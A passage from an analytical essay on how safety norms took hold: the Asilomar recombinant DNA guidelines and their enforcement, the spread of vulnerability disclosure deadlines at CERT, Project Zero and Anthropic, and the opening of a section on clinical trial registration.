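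The moratorium was also a much smaller request than Szilard's. It lasted about seven months and came with a plan for ending it, and Grace reports that the committee kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The sponsors were better known than the two refugees behind the 1939 pact, and several were past or future Nobel laureates. In Granovetter's terms, eleven prominent adopters at once would have met many other people's thresholds for joining.

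### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg's organising committee invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers also attended, as did 16 reporters who agreed not to file stories until the meeting was over.

Berg, Singer and James Watson all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack later said he would probably have explained away his own worries if they had affected his work. On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research hurt somebody. By most accounts, this frightened the audience and made them more willing to agree on recommendations the next day.

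The organisers expected no consensus and had planned to issue the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. The participants insisted on voting and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly, with Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg against. Cohen and Boyer later complained that the unpleasant atmosphere had made people afraid to say what they thought, so the majority may overstate how many were convinced.

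The Asilomar meeting recommended that research resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and that scientists continue to put off a few others. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the day Asilomar ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work.

### How the guidelines worked

NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, released the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They sorted experiments by the source of the DNA and the method of cloning, and gave each a level of physical containment (the building and working practices) and a level of biological containment (the use of bacteria that would not survive if they escaped).

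| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | A laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
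| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

The two kinds of containment multiply each other's effect. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. If a researcher spilled that much of an EK2 strain and all of it reached the outside world, about 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10 cells should survive. If the laboratory's physical precautions stopped 99 such spills in 100, the average would fall to 0.1 survivors per spill. The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently and that only one cell in 10⁸ of the weakened strain survives outside the laboratory. Grace reports that the strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

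Suppose a university group wanted to clone the gene for rat insulin, as several did in 1976. The guidelines generally called for P3 and EK2 for DNA from mammals other than primates. P3 required a laboratory with negative air pressure, and EK2 required a weakened strain of *E. coli* and a plasmid that NIH had certified for use with it. The RAC first reviewed the safety data, and the NIH director then had to sign the certification. The university's biosafety committee checked the laboratory and the plan, and NIH kept a signed agreement covering the work on file.

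A group that ignored the NIH guidelines could lose its grant. The threat was serious for most academics because NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research. Withdrawing a grant was also easier than imposing a legal penalty, because NIH did not need to prove a crime. Fredrickson wanted guidelines rather than regulations partly because scientists would accept them more readily and partly because NIH could revise them as evidence came in.

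### The known violations

A researcher at UCSF began work on the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Boyer had asked NIH in December 1976 to approve the plasmid, pBR322, which came from his laboratory and made cloning much easier. The RAC approved it provisionally in mid-January 1977 but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned the news to his laboratory, and somebody there told Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher at UCSF who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently did not realise that approval and certification were different, and he started the insulin work. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

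Cook-Deegan reports that Ullrich learned on 4 February that the plasmid, pBR322, was not certified, and confirmed on 2 March that he had cloned the gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chair spoke to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the experiment with an older plasmid that NIH certified in April, and UCSF announced the result on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. NIH certified pBR322 in July. By then, data from the University of Washington had shown that it was safer than the alternatives, including the plasmid Ullrich had switched to in order to follow the rules.

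*Science* broke the story in September 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so much faster under the guidelines than a rival group at Harvard. The university and NIH both investigated, and neither punished anyone. In a 1995 patent case, a federal judge doubted that the investigations had uncovered everything, but the parties still disputed what had happened after the researchers learned of their mistake.

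Soon after the UCSF story, an environmental group learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no signed agreement on file for Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had helped write the guidelines but thought the dangers were imaginary. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. The investigators eventually found a paperwork mix-up but no breach of the safety rules, which Thomas had followed in his laboratory despite complaining about them in public.

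Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), deliberately broke the NIH guidelines. In July 1980, while a UCLA committee was still considering his plans for human gene therapy, he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. He had to resign as head of his department. Cook-Deegan writes that NIH terminated several of his grants, but the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) reports that NIH withheld continued funding for only one grant, worth $162,283, and put conditions on the others. The board upheld this penalty and recorded that the guidelines covered Cline even where he had used non-federal money, because UCLA received NIH support. Cline had also broken the rules on human subjects, which was the more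 serious offence, so his punishment doesn't show what NIH would have done if he had broken only the recombinant DNA guidelines.

Cook-Deegan counts the UCSF and Cline cases as the only two known violations, but there was at least one more. According to AP's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended*, Samuel Ian Kennedy of the University of California, San Diego, admitted that he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus in breach of the guidelines. The university suspended him for one day, until it had secured his laboratory after a theft.

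Nobody seems to have checked a sample of laboratories, so the adoption rate is unknown. Outsiders did much to uncover breaches. A journalist exposed the UCSF case, and rumours among blood specialists led NIH to Cline. NIH's office for recombinant DNA described itself as "desperately understaffed". A quiet breach that interested no rival or reporter could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the guidelines clearly changed behaviour in the known cases. UCSF gave up the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned while it was racing rivals, and even an outspoken opponent at Harvard kept to the rules.

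### Companies without grants

The first biotechnology firms apparently followed the NIH guidelines, although many people had expected them not to and NIH had no grants to withhold from companies it did not fund. Grace writes that companies complied voluntarily and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to do so and more money to spend on safety. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies "compelled" the few private laboratories to comply.

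Both may be partly right. A firm that hoped to sell insulin would eventually need the Food and Drug Administration's approval, so it had reason to behave well before anyone ordered it to. A firm also had more to lose than a university if an accident led to lawsuits. In the decision rule from the first section, this means s is large even without a grant at stake. But the evidence about firms is weaker than the evidence about universities, because outsiders had fewer ways to learn what a private laboratory was doing.

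### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had reassured the public, but according to Time they had set off a run of alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. The strongest local reaction came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, where Mayor Alfred Vellucci fiercely criticized the research. After contentious hearings, evidently in the summer of 1976 (the National Library of Medicine gives 1977), the city council imposed its own moratorium. The council lifted the moratorium in early 1977 but kept local oversight, with a committee to inspect laboratories and review their containment. Non-scientists made up most of the city's review board. Several other local governments passed similar measures.

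Congress considered going further. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills to regulate the research. Two were already before Congress in March 1977, when observers assumed that some law would pass. Fredrickson's staff had drafted one modest bill, mainly to override local rules, but more ambitious proposals soon overtook it. Fredrickson used the prospect of legislation to keep scientists compliant, telling them in effect that what Congress had in mind was worse than the RAC.

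None of the bills became law. Some members of Congress wanted strict penalties, while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local government. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a lobbying campaign against legislation, and the cloning of insulin drew attention to the possible benefits of the research. Berg believes the prospect of commercial products did the most to end interest in a ban. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the UCSF violation had become public in the spring of 1977, at the height of the debate, it might have led to a stricter law.

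The threat of regulation explains researchers' caution in the later period better than at the beginning. Congress was hardly involved when Berg's committee published its letter in 1974, and concern about the hazard seems to have been enough to bring about a short halt. By Asilomar, many participants wanted to keep outsiders from taking control, and by 1977 researchers understood that one scandal could lead to a law restricting all of them. Each laboratory was still tempted, as noted in the first section, to leave the work of preventing regulation to others. NIH largely removed that temptation, since a laboratory that broke the rules risked its own grant as well as everyone's freedom.

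### Relaxing the rules

Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They eased containment requirements for experiments with *E. coli* and gave researchers' home institutions more responsibility for enforcement. NIH amended the guidelines four more times by the end of 1980 and continued to loosen them in the following years.

Several kinds of evidence lay behind this. Tests had shown that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was one of the safest systems available. Other work showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so what the laboratory was producing had some precedent. In the most direct test, published in early 1979, NIH scientists inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. They gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected. This was close to the accident that Pollack had feared, though it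 tested only one virus and one kind of host.

NIH also pointed out that no experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm. This was weak support for relaxing the rules, because the experiments had taken place under strict containment. The later record is stronger evidence because researchers have worked under far looser rules. The National Library of Medicine reports that thirty years of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ.

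If the danger was so small, the precautions prevented few if any of the disasters scientists had feared, but they did leave better habits. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count improved physical safety in laboratories among the most important results of Asilomar, since it forced training on newcomers whose handling of microbes had shocked experienced colleagues. The scientists could also loosen the rules without waiting for a divided Congress to amend a law, which was very useful because the evidence turned out to be reassuring. It is much less certain that the same people would have tightened the rules as readily, since they wanted to get on with their experiments.

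### Who decided what counted as a risk

The Asilomar organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. They asked how to do the experiments safely, and left aside whether society wanted what the experiments would make possible. One working group did call for a treaty against military uses. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest in regulating research it also paid for.

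*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) brings together later criticism from Ben Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff and other scholars of science and democracy. Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's admirers get democracy wrong because the public, and not only the people who stand to profit from a technology, should help decide what it is for. In this view, calling the problem one of laboratory safety settled the matter in advance, because it made molecular biologists the obvious experts and left everyone else to wait for their conclusions. Jasanoff and Hurlbut have proposed new global institutions that would bring a wider range of views into such decisions.

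Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. A few days of discussion could produce agreement about how to contain a bacterium, but not about the morality of altering human beings, and both men think the format is poorly suited to a dispute like the one over stem cells. Berg adds that the reporters kept Asilomar from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everybody else had to accept.

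The reply is a good explanation of how the scientists reached agreement, but it doesn't really answer the objection about who had the right to set the agenda. Reporters could describe the discussion but had no say in what it covered. Later events also suggest that the organisers had less to fear from outsiders than they thought. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added lay members to the RAC. Fredrickson worried that they would not understand the science, but he came to support the change because it calmed the political dispute. The question of altering people returned within a few years anyway. Religious leaders wrote to President Carter about it in June 1980, a month before Cline treated his patients, and the RAC later reviewed human gene therapy in public.

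At a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, the participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become polarised, and many scientists now had commercial interests in the results. Organisers of later meetings on gene editing, geoengineering and AI still borrowed the format, and the AI meeting produced the 2017 Asilomar AI principles.

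### NIH's 2026 draft

On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed a policy to replace the guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves natural disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease). The existing guidelines apply only to recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory can grow a dangerous natural bacterium without being covered by them. A separate federal policy bars funding for the riskiest pathogen experiments.

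The draft would also apply to research that NIH does not fund, if the institution receives any NIH money. NIH's *Notice of National Biosafety Stewardship Month and Health and Safety Requirements* shows that the existing guidelines already cover all recombinant work at an institution with NIH funding for such research, whoever pays for it, so the change is smaller than it may appear. Under the draft, NIH funding for any kind of research would be enough. For example, a university that took NIH money only for a study of diet would have to apply the policy to a privately funded project on a natural pathogen.

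The draft would loosen the rules for low-risk work. One member of a biosafety committee could approve some experiments for the whole committee, and institutions would no longer report minor incidents to NIH (NIH, 2026). But they would have to post every incident report on a public website. Outsiders now have to request these reports from NIH, much as the environmental group did in the Thomas case. Publication should make serious problems easier to spot, though it could also tempt laboratories to report less.

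The comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH had not issued a final policy by early December. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH issues the final version, so the old guidelines remain in force. NIH also asked for ideas on encouraging voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund. The new policy would not cover companies with no NIH money, just as the 1976 guidelines did not.

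## Disclosing security flaws: how the 90-day deadline spread

NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA because it paid for most of the work. Computer security has never had a funder with that much control. Anyone with a computer can look for flaws in software, and whoever finds one must decide whom to tell. If they publish, attackers learn about the flaw before users can protect themselves. If they tell only the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), the vendor may leave it unfixed for years, because repairs cost money and customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. During that time, an attacker may find the same flaw and use it.

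Under non-disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw from the public indefinitely, whether or not the vendor knows. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defines full disclosure as sharing everything about an attack with the public immediately. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. Most security researchers now regard coordinated disclosure as good practice, but they still argue about how long to wait. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, did much to make 90 days the usual deadline. In November 2026, the team decided that 90 days was too long.

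### The first deadlines

CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security incidents, opened at Carnegie Mellon University in November 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. It reported flaws to vendors and generally kept them private until the vendors had a fix. Critics thought this let vendors take as long as they liked. According to *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history of disclosure policies, people were discussing flaws openly on the mailing list Bugtraq by November 1993.

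Publishing flaws also helped the careers of the people who found them. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes how hackers in the 1990s established themselves as employable security experts, partly by negotiating the practice of full disclosure. In the decision rule from the first section, staying silent therefore meant losing a professional benefit as well as giving up a principle.

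In June 2000 a researcher known as rain forest puppy posted guidelines called RFPolicy to Bugtraq. Vendors had been complaining that researchers never gave them a chance to respond, or had broken an unwritten rule about notice. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), rain forest puppy promised to follow the guidelines and invited anyone else to use or modify them. Under a revised version that October, vendors were expected to reply within five working days and keep in touch, but they had no deadline for a fix. In Granovetter's terms, rain forest puppy had a threshold of zero, and others followed. Steven Christey, who co-wrote a proposed internet standard on disclosure, said in *it's all about timing* (2002) that much of the proposal was based on RFPolicy.

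In October 2000, CERT, by then called CERT/CC, announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair required a change to an established standard. CERT/CC called 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet" (Route Fifty, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives the same limit.

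### The complaint about "information anarchy"

Several worms caused expensive damage in 2001, and Microsoft blamed some of it on researchers. Culp (2001), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that each worm exploited a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some worms had copied the published code. Culp also argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, and that publication hadn't frightened them into installing patches, which had been available for as much as a year before some of the worms spread.

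That last point supports withholding attack instructions, but it adds little to the case against deadlines. If patches already existed, a researcher who had waited for the vendor's fix would have published before these worms anyway. Culp conceded that most researchers already told vendors first. He wanted them to stop publishing attack instructions altogether, and suggested that customers ask security consultants about their policy before hiring them. Large companies and security vendors liked the essay, but nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied in Crypto-Gram (2001) that Microsoft was leading an effort to restrict the flow of information about flaws.

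Later research partly supports Culp. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them to more targets, but didn't change their total volume. The comparison is observational, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. It supports giving vendors some warning, but doesn't show that secrecy would have prevented the attacks.

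The two sides moved closer over the next decade. Christey and Chris Wysopal's draft standard of February 2002 gave duties to vendors as well as researchers, but it expired without being adopted. In 2010 Microsoft renamed its preferred approach from "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure, dropping the implication that other approaches were irresponsible. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard in 2013 on how vendors should handle reports internally, and another in 2014 on disclosure. These gave companies a procedure to copy, but ISO cannot penalise a company that ignores them.

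Bug bounties gave researchers a financial reason to report flaws to the vendor first. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, and Bugcrowd and HackerOne, both founded in 2012, made a business of running such programs for other companies. A company that pays for reports can set conditions, which often require the researcher to stay silent until the company agrees to publication. If the company never fixes the flaw, the bounty can become a payment for keeping it secret.

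Researchers also needed some assurance that vendors would not sue them for reporting flaws. Bugcrowd's July 2014 template policy promised no legal action against people who followed it and set a 90-day period. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge researchers who qualified as acting in good faith, but this did not prevent private lawsuits.

### Project Zero's 90 days

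Google announced Project Zero in July 2014. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The new team gave every vendor 90 days and then published, whether or not the vendor was ready.

In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft complained publicly. The next month Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had committed to releasing a fix within that time. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85 percent of the 154 repaired flaws within 90 days. Adobe had met the deadline for all 37 flaws in its Flash player, which ran on an unusually wide range of systems.

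By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had handled 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch. It therefore counts 95.5 percent as fixed under deadline. The figures since the grace period began are more informative:

| Outcome, February 2015 to July 2025 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
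| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

Vendors fixed about the same share of flaws within 90 days in the later record as in early 2015, although the earlier figure left out flaws they had not yet fixed. They seem to have adjusted to the deadline quickly and then improved little by this measure, though they may have become faster within the 90 days. Project Zero says one vendor cut its response time by 40 percent over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

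This record has no comparison group. Project Zero recalls slower fixes before 2014, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison, but software companies were changing how they issued updates in those years anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported. The figures also cover only vendors' behavior, not the adoption rate among researchers, meaning the share who warn a vendor and then publish on time.

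Still, researchers and journalists treated the deadline as normal within a few years. *About Project Zero* (2019) quotes an article that credits the team with normalising a practice that had once been more controversial. CERT/CC had set a shorter deadline 14 years before Project Zero did, but it promised to negotiate other dates when necessary. Project Zero steadily found serious flaws, had a wealthy employer, and rarely made exceptions. A vendor that missed the date could be almost certain that Project Zero would publish the flaw, so p in the decision rule was close to 1.

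### Does disclosure make vendors patch faster?

In the best-known study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used data from 2001 to 2003, before most vendors had regular procedures for fixing flaws. They compared how quickly vendors patched public flaws with how quickly they patched flaws only the vendor knew about. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

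Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data and found the opposite pattern in the raw figures, with publicly disclosed flaws staying unpatched for longer. The blog suggested that finders tended to report the worst flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, it concluded that privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer to patch than publicly disclosed ones, or 63 percent longer in a revised model.

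The blog seems to have misread the direction of the effect in its model. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive effect for private reports should mean faster patches, as in the raw data. Unless the blog mislabelled the variable, its reanalysis contradicts its conclusion. Both versions also explained little of the variation in patch times. The original result remains plausible and fits Project Zero's experience, but the reanalysis doesn't confirm it.

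A patch can also put users in danger. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a publicly known flaw reduced attacks on it, but patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. Attackers probably compared the software before and after the patch to see what had changed, then attacked people who had not installed the patch.

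In 2021 Project Zero tried to give users more time to install patches. If a vendor met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details. This "90 + 30" rule depended on attackers needing much of that month to work out the flaw for themselves.

### The change of 13 November 2026

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of whether or when it was fixed. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero calls this policy "Full X", where X is the number of days. The table shows how many days after the report Project Zero would publish in several cases.

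| Patch reaches users | 90 + 30 rule | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 47 | 77 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 90 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 100, with grace period | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Never | 90 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

For now, the new rule brings publication forward only for vendors that take more than 60 days to release a patch. Details of a flaw patched on day 10 stay private for longer than before, unless the vendor asks Project Zero to publish early. The later stages are much stricter. A vendor that needs 47 days would still release its patch before publication in 2027, but not in 2028.

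Silvanovich's main reason is that large language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that an attacker independently discovers a reported flaw. Over 90 days, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 9 percent. If AI raises the daily chance to 1 percent, the chance is about 60 percent over 90 days and 26 percent over 30. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published reliable real ones, but they show why a reasonable waiting period depends on how easily other people can find the flaw.

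Models also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as roughly zero, so waiting another 30 days after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It can no longer negotiate with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed, but it can easily automate a fixed number of days.

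Vendors worried most that a sudden change would expose users to attacks while companies were still improving their procedures. They also said that a very short deadline might make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones, and that companies unable to meet it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over about 14 months. This addresses the risks of exposing users and of companies giving up reasonably well. It does less to keep vendors from neglecting more serious flaws, a problem that will probably get worse as the deadline shortens. Project Zero had earlier responded to that concern by arguing that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by importance again.

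The change also weakens an old Project Zero argument that publishing an unfixed flaw did little to help attackers, because turning the report into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. If AI has made that work easy, publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than it was in 2019. But secrecy also protects users less, since attackers may find the flaw on their own. The case for a shorter deadline depends on the weaker protection from secrecy mattering more than the added danger of publishing, or on vendors speeding up enough that few flaws remain unfixed at the deadline. By early December 2026, there was little evidence for either.

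### Five exceptions in twelve years

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a delay when publication is likely to harm users on a very large scale and waiting would help. The team has granted one five times in 12 years. Its earlier list names ten extended cases, which appear to fall into five groups:

- a flaw in Apple's operating systems in 2016, published after 145 days
- Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, published after 216 days
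- a flaw that attackers were using against Windows in 2020, published after 23 days
- three flaws that attackers were using in October 2020, published after 98 to 101 days
- four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems in 2023, published after 136 to 174 days

The two 2020 groups had a deadline of seven days, which Project Zero still sets when attackers are already using a flaw. Silvanovich says the team will continue to allow rare exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown, but it will not set dates by severity, because attackers are just as likely to find a less serious flaw.

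### Anthropic's deadlines and the backlog

The AI company Anthropic seems to have been the first to make a similar change. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero's announcement, cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to reports from 1 January 2027, a year before Project Zero reaches 30 days. Three days is very little time to write a new policy, so the two organisations were probably responding to the same developments.

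Anthropic's and Project Zero's disclosure policies differ on two points. Anthropic gives vendors longer to fix less serious flaws, whereas Project Zero doesn't adjust its deadline for severity. Anthropic also waits 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, a kind of delay that Project Zero considers pointless.

Anthropic disclosed that some serious flaws it had reported were past its 90-day deadline and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, so they will have had at least 120 days in all. Anthropic did not say how many flaws this affects. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Because Anthropic did not publish on time, maintainers also have less reason to believe its next deadline.

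A shorter deadline works only if the people responsible for the software can keep up. Suppose volunteers who maintain a free program can fix 5 flaws a month, and an AI company sends them 20. The backlog then grows by 15 a month whatever the deadline. With a strict 30-day limit, most of those flaws would become public without a fix. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending large batches and includes a suggested patch where possible. Its new deadlines don't cover flaws that AI has found but no human has reviewed, and Zorz notes that the company did not say what deadline applies to those.

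The European Union has begun to put some of these duties into law. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product they sell in the EU. This duty doesn't cover the much larger number of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. From December 2027, the act will also require manufacturers to have a policy on coordinated disclosure, even if they don't care what researchers think.

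### Chips and ciphers that no patch can fix

If a cipher built into a chip has a flaw, the manufacturer may have to replace every device that contains the chip. People used the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip made by the Dutch company NXP, to open office doors and pay fares on public transport in London and the Netherlands. NXP kept the chip's cipher secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen reconstructed the cipher and found that they could recover the chip's 48-bit key in under a second, after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader. Trying all 2⁴⁸ keys at a million a second would have taken about nine years.

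The researchers told NXP and the Dutch government in March and planned to publish at a conference in October. NXP could not repair the cards in people's wallets by then, and it asked a court in Arnhem to stop the paper. The court refused in July, holding that freedom of expression protected the publication and that any damage would come from NXP's sale of a flawed chip rather than from an article describing the flaw. The researchers published "Dismantling MIFARE Classic" that October.

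The ruling strengthened coordinated disclosure in the Netherlands. Researchers there could now cite a case in which researchers had given the maker months of warning and then published over its objections. In 2013 the Dutch government issued guidelines that suggested 60 days for software flaws and six months for hardware flaws. But one Dutch court's preliminary ruling could not settle the question elsewhere, and an English court soon ruled the other way.

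Two researchers from the same university and Flavio Garcia, a co-author of the Mifare paper who had moved to Birmingham, found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a cipher used in car keys. They told the chip's manufacturer in late 2012, about nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen, which used the chip, went to the High Court in London, and in June 2013 a judge there temporarily barred the researchers from publishing the full paper. They had extracted the cipher from a program sold on the internet. The judge thought it likely that whoever wrote the program had misused confidential information, and also gave weight to the risk of car theft. The paper appeared in 2015, after the parties agreed to remove one sentence.

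The two cases suggest that giving notice helps researchers in court but does not guarantee that they can publish. Where they got their information matters too. The Megamos ruling delayed publication by two years but did not fix the cars already on the road, so during that time their owners relied on the weakness staying secret.

Researchers who break a widely used cryptographic algorithm now often publish the weakness but hold back the code for exploiting it. In February 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI announced that they had made two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. SHA-1 was a standard method for checking that nobody had altered a file, so a forger could use the flaw to swap one document for another. The team published the two files at once but waited 90 days to release the code for making more. Cryptographers had been warning about SHA-1 for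 over a decade, so keeping the result secret would have protected few people. Announcing it gave the remaining users a reason to switch.

Some cases need much longer than 90 days. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue found serious weaknesses in TETRA, a radio system that police and other emergency services use in many countries. One of its ciphers nominally had an 80-bit key, but the design reduced it to 32 bits, leaving about 4 billion possible keys. The firm began warning the authorities and manufacturers in late 2021 and went public in July 2023. Users could install new software on some radios, but others needed a stronger cipher or an extra layer of encryption.

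Since 2000, CERT/CC has made an exception to its deadline when a fix requires changing an established standard, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable when a fix requires a new technical specification. Hall and colleagues report that papers describing attacks were once controversial but are now common at security conferences, where the field generally expects authors to also suggest a remedy. For a broken cipher, that usually means telling users what to replace it with.

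## Registering clinical trials: what journals and law each achieved

Security researchers argue about how long to delay publication, but in medicine a more common problem is that results never appear. A clinical trial is an experiment that compares treatments in human volunteers. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor, the company, university or agency responsible for it, listed it on a public register before recruiting patients. Registrations jumped within months. American and European laws also require many sponsors to post their results, but sponsors have often ignored these laws and regulators have rarely punished them.

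### How missing results mislead doctors

If sponsors publish only their successful trials, a drug looks safer and more effective than it is. *Registering clinical trials*, a 1999 article in the BMJ, gives the example of lorcainide, one of a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. A trial suggested that lorcainide increased deaths among heart attack patients, but the results stayed unpublished for over a decade. Doctors kept using drugs of this class, which by the article's estimate shortened the lives of up to 70,000 Americans a year. Publishing the trial would have given doctors an early warning, though it would not have saved all of these patients.

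*Clinical trial data on CTIS*, by the transparency campaigner Till Bruckner (2024), cites a study in which only about 70 percent of 74 completed antidepressant trials had reached medical journals. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results that linked its antidepressant paroxetine to suicidal thoughts in children.

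A published trial can mislead too. Researchers are supposed to choose a primary outcome in advance, such as deaths within a year, as the main test of whether the treatment works. If they instead measure many outcomes and present whichever one improved, they will often report a success that is due to chance. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat.

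### Two decades of appeals

A register addresses both problems if sponsors enter every trial and its primary outcome before starting. Anyone can then see which trials were never published and which outcomes changed. R. J. Simes suggested registration in 1986, and other researchers continued to argue for it, but they had nothing to withhold from sponsors that ignored them. A company that registered its trials also revealed its plans to rivals that kept their own plans private.

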